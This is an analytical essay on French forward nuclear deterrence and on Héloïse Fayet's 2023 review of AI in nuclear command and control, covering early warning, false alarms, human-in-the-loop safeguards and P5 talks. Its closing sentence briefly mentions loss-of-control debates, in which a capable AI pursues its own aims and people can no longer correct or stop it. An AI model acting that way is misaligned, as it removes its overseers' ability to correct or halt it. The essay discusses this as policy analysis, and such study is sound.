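Fayet answered Colby that the French model was different. The United States promises to defend its allies' interests, whereas France defends its own vital interests, some of which lie outside its borders. This distinction clarifies the concept but doesn't show that Russia would believe it. In an article that addresses this problem more directly, Fayet and Dolzikova concede that the small size and limited flexibility of the French and British arsenals "greatly limit" what the two countries can credibly promise, and that the argument from shared geography weakens with distance from France.

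Lozier replies that a few submarines are enough for France because it threatens damage from which no country could recover, whereas a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces would require a very large arsenal. According to Macron, a single submarine carries as much explosive power as all the bombs that fell on Europe in the Second World War.

That reply doesn't cover the case that Dolzikova and Fayet worry about most, in which Russia might invade a NATO country, start to lose, and fire one or two small nuclear weapons to make the alliance stop. France has no small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. It could fire its single nuclear warning shot or threaten devastation, but Moscow might not believe that France would invite its own destruction over a limited strike elsewhere. Dolzikova and Fayet want European long-range conventional missiles to provide options short of nuclear use, and missile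 defences to convince Russia that Europe could withstand its retaliation. ELSA and JEWEL are still in their early stages, so this plan is more for the 2030s than for 2026. The critics' objection is therefore weak on the number of French warheads, but much stronger on the lack of options between conventional war and nuclear devastation.

France has expressed its political commitment in a formal declaration as well as in speeches. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, France and the United Kingdom agreed that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. Macron also argued that other nuclear alliances, even those with plans and procedures, do not offer a strict guarantee either. Dolzikova and Fayet add that French strategic aircraft in an allied country would act as "trip-wires", because Russia would probably attack them early in a war, giving France a reason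 of its own to respond.

This is the best reply to the doubt about commitment, but it depends on a president sending the aircraft during a crisis, when doing so would be most dangerous. French soldiers are already in Estonia, so Fayet's 2025 advice to strengthen the eastern flank may answer Kühn's objection better than the more spectacular offer of nuclear-capable Rafales, although a few hundred soldiers are a modest commitment. Protecting the Baltic states would also extend the older French idea of vital interests. By Fayet's account, in the 1970s it implicitly covered only West Germany, the Benelux countries and northern Italy, because France could not have survived an invasion of its immediate neighbours. Pincé (2026), in *Européanisation de la dissuasion*, argues that a strictly geographical definition is no longer tenable. Fayet's case for protecting the Baltic states already goes beyond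 geography, because it rests on NATO's credibility.

Like the sceptics, Fayet does not think that France can replace the American nuclear umbrella, but they disagree about whether an uncertain French response adds much to it. Lozier and the ministry believe that a separate decision-maker in Paris makes an attack harder to plan. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, agrees that forward deterrence can strengthen European security, but only if France coordinates carefully with NATO. Otherwise, allies could send conflicting signals, quarrel over bases and grow more anxious about American protection.

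French politics could decide the future of forward deterrence before strategic considerations do. Before the speech, opponents accused Macron of treason and of sharing the nuclear "button" with Germany. Their reaction afterwards was mild, which Fayet took as a sign that the policy might last. But the president alone controls French nuclear policy, so whoever wins the 2027 election can abandon forward deterrence. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) presents the policy as a race to build a European deterrent before French politics can undo it. Fayet's own condition is that the arrangements with allies outlast Macron's presidency.

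## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and decision-making

Even a president who alone can order a nuclear strike depends on other people and on machines to learn of an attack and pass on the order. Specialists call these people, procedures and systems nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. According to *Les systèmes de commandement, contrôle et communications nucléaires (NC3)* (de Quadros Rocha, 2024), NC3 must provide a command that is always available, several separate ways of sending an order, and infrastructure that can withstand an attack.

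During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union automated parts of nuclear early warning, missile targeting and the planning of launch orders (Saltini, 2023, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*). Both countries learned from false alarms that people had to check the results. Those programs followed fixed rules, whereas most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) learns patterns from data, and even specialists find it hard to trace how it reached an answer.

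### Fayet's 2023 review

Fayet's review of French writing on military AI came out on 13 November 2023. It was one of four national reviews that the European Leadership Network commissioned; the others covered China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the project. Saltini, the network's research coordinator, then drew on all four reviews to compare the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the P5).

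Fayet used official strategies and speeches, studies by French researchers, and articles officers wrote during their higher military education. She thought the officers might be better informed than think tanks. Much of the paper reports other people's arguments, chiefly those of Benjamin Hautecouverture, a researcher at the Foundation for Strategic Research, and General Pierre Réal, who wrote about AI while at a French staff college. Most of what she quotes on AI and nuclear weapons dates from 2018 or 2019, before chatbots made large language models familiar. She says little about the differences between kinds of AI, which are central to Saltini's report because Saltini considers the newest models too opaque and unreliable for nuclear decisions.

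Fayet found that none of the official French documents directly addressed AI in NC3, and that only a few academic and think tank papers did, while English-speaking scholars had already written books on AI and nuclear strategy. She gave three reasons for the gap. France has few experts on these questions, many people thought the technology too immature to deserve serious research or a place in doctrine, and the French debate on deterrence is conservative. Most officials in the field regarded AI as a "non-subject" that would spoil the "purity" of deterrence.

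Fayet says the French avoid discussing AI in nuclear command because they believe either that it is so dangerous that mentioning it invites catastrophe, or that nuclear command is so sensitive that AI will never enter it. She also reported that disarmament campaigners had criticized an earlier study of military AI by Ifri, her own institute, for leaving out nuclear deterrence.

Secrecy probably explains some of this silence too. Fayet notes that nuclear strategy belongs to the president and his personal chief of staff, so the military centre that publishes exploratory papers on AI could not discuss it. But in January 2023 Emmanuel Chiva, the head of arms procurement, told deputies that France's competitors and adversaries already used AI to improve early warning, and that this did not undermine French deterrence. He wanted France to keep following developments, with 2050 or 2060 in mind.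 At the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France had also joined the United States and the United Kingdom in proposing that nuclear-weapon states keep human control over every critical action in a decision to use nuclear weapons. Fayet's finding therefore concerns published strategy and doctrine, and French planners may have studied the question privately.

### Why AI was officially no threat to French deterrence

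France relies for deterrence on submarines that could retaliate after an attack, and on the option of a single nuclear warning strike. It has no early-warning system of its own and does not plan to fire its missiles before an enemy's arrive, which would require detecting an attack reliably within minutes. Better or worse warning software would change little in the threat France poses. Fayet accordingly reported that AI was "officially not a concern" for the credibility of French deterrence, though French analysts did worry about how other nuclear powers might use it.

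The official position has weak points, and some of them appear in Fayet's own sources. She describes French nuclear forces as limited to a second strike and the warning, but France has never promised to wait for a nuclear attack before using the warning. More importantly, a second strike works only if the submarines stay hidden, and AI might help an enemy find them.

Réal pointed out that a nuclear air raid has to get past enemy fighters and anti-aircraft missiles like any other air raid. A nuclear power that refused AI even in its conventional forces could therefore weaken its deterrent. Fayet's examples of AI in such supporting roles include drones that could accompany the aircraft carrying French nuclear missiles and underwater drones that could help clear the channel submarines use near Brest. She also thinks that France probably uses AI in the computer simulations that certify its warheads,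 now that it no longer tests them.

France has no early-warning data of its own. If the Franco-German JEWEL project succeeds, French leaders will have such data and will have to decide how far software should interpret it.

### A missile warning

Fayet writes that if sensors indicate the launch of an intercontinental missile, the military has, at best, a few minutes to assess the warning, brief political leaders on the options and carry out their choice. The options could include firing interceptors, alerting the population or preparing a nuclear response.

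Software could compare readings from several sensors, estimate where the missile was heading and prepare a summary for the president. Réal welcomed any such help, which he thought could save time on dialogue, analysis and even requests to the other side for an explanation. Vincent Boulanin, a French researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), similarly told French-speaking media in 2019 that speed of reaction is vital in a nuclear crisis, so rapid analysis can give political leaders more time to decide. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, also thinks that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understand its risks better.

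The obvious risk is a false alarm. Saltini warns that a single wrong output could make a natural phenomenon look like a missile attack. Nuclear crises are rare, so developers would have to train such a system partly on invented data, and nobody could be sure how it would perform in a real crisis.

Fayet is also concerned about how states would use better detection. A government that doubted its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might invest heavily in AI-assisted warning and prepare to launch as soon as the system confirmed an attack. Faster analysis would then support a more dangerous policy instead of giving the president more time to think.

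Corentin Brustlein, a former head of Ifri's Security Studies Center, described a different danger in a 2018 interview that Fayet quotes. Mobile missile launchers survive by moving, and submarines by hiding. If AI could find them by sifting large amounts of intelligence, a country might fear losing them and use them earlier in a crisis. Brustlein was more cautious than Fayet's English translation suggests. She translates him as saying that AI "is going to enhance" military intelligence, but his French begins with "On pense que" ("It is thought that").

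Boulanin and Brustlein can both be right, because Boulanin is discussing a country's own warning system and Brustlein a rival's search for that country's weapons. The danger Brustlein describes is harder to remove, because a government can decide how much to trust software in its own command centre but has much less control over how well a rival tracks its submarines.

### Trusting the machine, and fearing the other side's

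The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person must make the critical decision. In the French military documents Fayet reviewed, software suggests ranked options and a commander chooses among them. She calls fully automating a nuclear response "unthinkable in France". Réal wrote that French doctrine could not accept an AI that carried out an entire nuclear mission without supervision, whatever other powers did.

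Hautecouverture worried more about commanders trusting machines too much than about machines replacing them. A commander may stop questioning an algorithm that has been right many times. Fayet replies that such risks are not specific to AI and that people need training too, especially those who work with nuclear weapons. Training may help, but one of the military concepts she summarises requires commanders to examine the software's suggestions critically only while the pace of operations allows it, which it might not after a missile warning.

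Saltini reports that many participants in the European Leadership Network's crisis exercises, who included analysts and defence practitioners from all the P5 states, preferred traditional systems to AI for both early warning and data analysis. Younger participants seemed more willing to trust AI. Participants also tended to accept its advice when it matched what they already believed, so a leader who wanted to escalate might treat a matching recommendation as confirmation. A tabletop exercise is weak evidence of how a president would behave, but the finding suggests that a human in the loop will not always correct a machine's mistakes.

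Uncertainty about an opponent's AI could also affect a decision. Réal imagined France facing a country that boasted about the role of AI in its nuclear forces. If French leaders overestimated how much that country had delegated to machines, they might hold back for fear of setting off an escalation that nobody could stop. He called this self-deterrence. Fayet concludes that ambiguity about AI could become an additional deterrent. A country could then gain from exaggerating its automation, and in a crisis its opponents would have no safe way to tell whether it was bluffing.

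### Is speed the real problem?

Fayet concludes that "more than AI, it is the increase in the speed of operations" that is seen as a source of strategic instability. She is summarizing views in the French literature and does not report a test of which factor matters more. Some of her sources support this reading. A French military paper from 2022 predicted that automation would further shorten the time available for decisions, and another warned of a runaway command process.

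But AI is one of the causes of that speed, so it is difficult to blame the speed without also blaming AI. Fast analysis can also help, as Boulanin argued, but if weapons and command systems speed up too much, people lose the time it saved.

The review also describes two problems that slower decisions would not solve. The first is detection, since the submarines Brustlein discusses become vulnerable if an enemy can find them, even if that takes weeks. The second is ignorance about the other side, which causes the self-deterrence Réal describes. Fayet follows her remark on speed with a passage from Hautecouverture, who considers nuclear-armed states' ignorance of one another's technology a risk in itself and wants them to coordinate.

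### What became of her recommendations

Fayet first recommended that France build a larger community of researchers, officials and companies working on AI and nuclear deterrence. She suggested scholarships, a university chair or a seminar, and called for more research in French. There has been some progress. De Quadros Rocha's 2024 study of French NC3, published by a research institute at the University of Lyon III, cites her paper. The study has sections on anti-satellite weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, but none on AI. He still found such studies less common in France than elsewhere. French-language work on AI in nuclear command has also appeared in Belgium.

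Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who directs Ifri's centre on the geopolitics of technology, published a book on war and AI in 2024. In *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026) writes that AI and robots already feature in the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and that people could quickly lose control of whole areas of military operations. One of Fayet's three reasons for the French silence was the belief that AI was too immature to study, which has become hard to defend. Her other two reasons may still apply, since the new French research on AI mostly concerns war in general.

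Her second recommendation was to bring computer scientists together with nuclear and international relations specialists, because misunderstandings about AI lead to bad analysis of its military effects. An American example is the February 2026 roundtable of people from industry, universities, government and philanthropy that informed the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Participants saw considerable room for policies to reduce the risks of AI in NC3. It is unclear whether France has held a similar roundtable.

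The third recommendation was for a P5 initiative, including a joint statement on keeping humans in the loop and stronger means of communication in a crisis. This had not happened by September 2025. In *Une maîtrise des armements en panne ?* (2025), an article for Ifri's annual report, Fayet wrote that the United States had launched a P5 process on AI in 2023 but that it had produced no agreement. She described the P5 as split between China and Russia on one side and an increasingly disunited West on the other.

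US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fayet's 2025 article describes a broader commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems entirely. The retired American general Jack Shanahan gives a narrower account in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), citing the agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. That would still allow AI to interpret a missile warning or suggest a response, which are the uses that most of the French debate concerns.

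Even the narrower promise is hard to check. In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) found that both countries were still opaque about the role of AI in their nuclear command almost a year later. Saltini had already warned in 2023 that the P5 all accepted the idea of a human in the loop but did not necessarily mean the same thing by it. SIPRI (2026) still notes a lack of official clarity in its comparison of how "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control" might apply to the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States. Saltini proposed a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3, which is more demanding than Fayet's proposal because it would restrict the software that informs a decision as well as protect the human role in making it.

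Neither proposal covers AI outside nuclear systems. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), assesses AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons and the credibility of second strikes as well as NC3. Every nuclear power could keep a human in the loop while its conventional forces used AI to hunt for a rival's submarines. Fayet's review cites Brustlein for this argument, but her proposed P5 statement would not address such uses of AI. China's position, as Saltini reports it, comes closer to addressing them, since it holds that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike one another's strategic forces. Verifying such a promise would be very difficult, particularly under water.

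### Her later remarks on AI

Fayet has written little about AI since 2023. Ifri still lists the effect of emerging technologies on strategic stability among her subjects, but none of the ten most recent publications on her page, from December 2024 to November 2026, is about AI. The October 2026 podcast on nuclear weapons and AI shows that she has not dropped the subject.

Her main later text is the 2025 article for Ifri's annual report, which discusses AI in only a few sentences. She says AI's effects on strategic stability are still unknown and wants arms control to adapt to it. She also sees an opportunity, because countries that cannot agree to limit their warheads might still agree that a new technology is dangerous. Her example is the Biden–Xi understanding.

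She is more pessimistic about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. United Nations talks have moved slowly because governments currently expect more benefit than danger from these weapons. She thinks the technology's immaturity is another obstacle to regulation, since no government wants to give up what might become a major battlefield advantage. In 2023 she had reported that immaturity was one French reason for not discussing AI in nuclear command.

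Fayet's 2023 review discusses the risks that commanders will trust a program too much, that leaders will have too little time, and that governments will misread one another's machines. She has no known published position on loss of control in the sense used in debates about advanced AI, where a highly capable system pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct or stop it.
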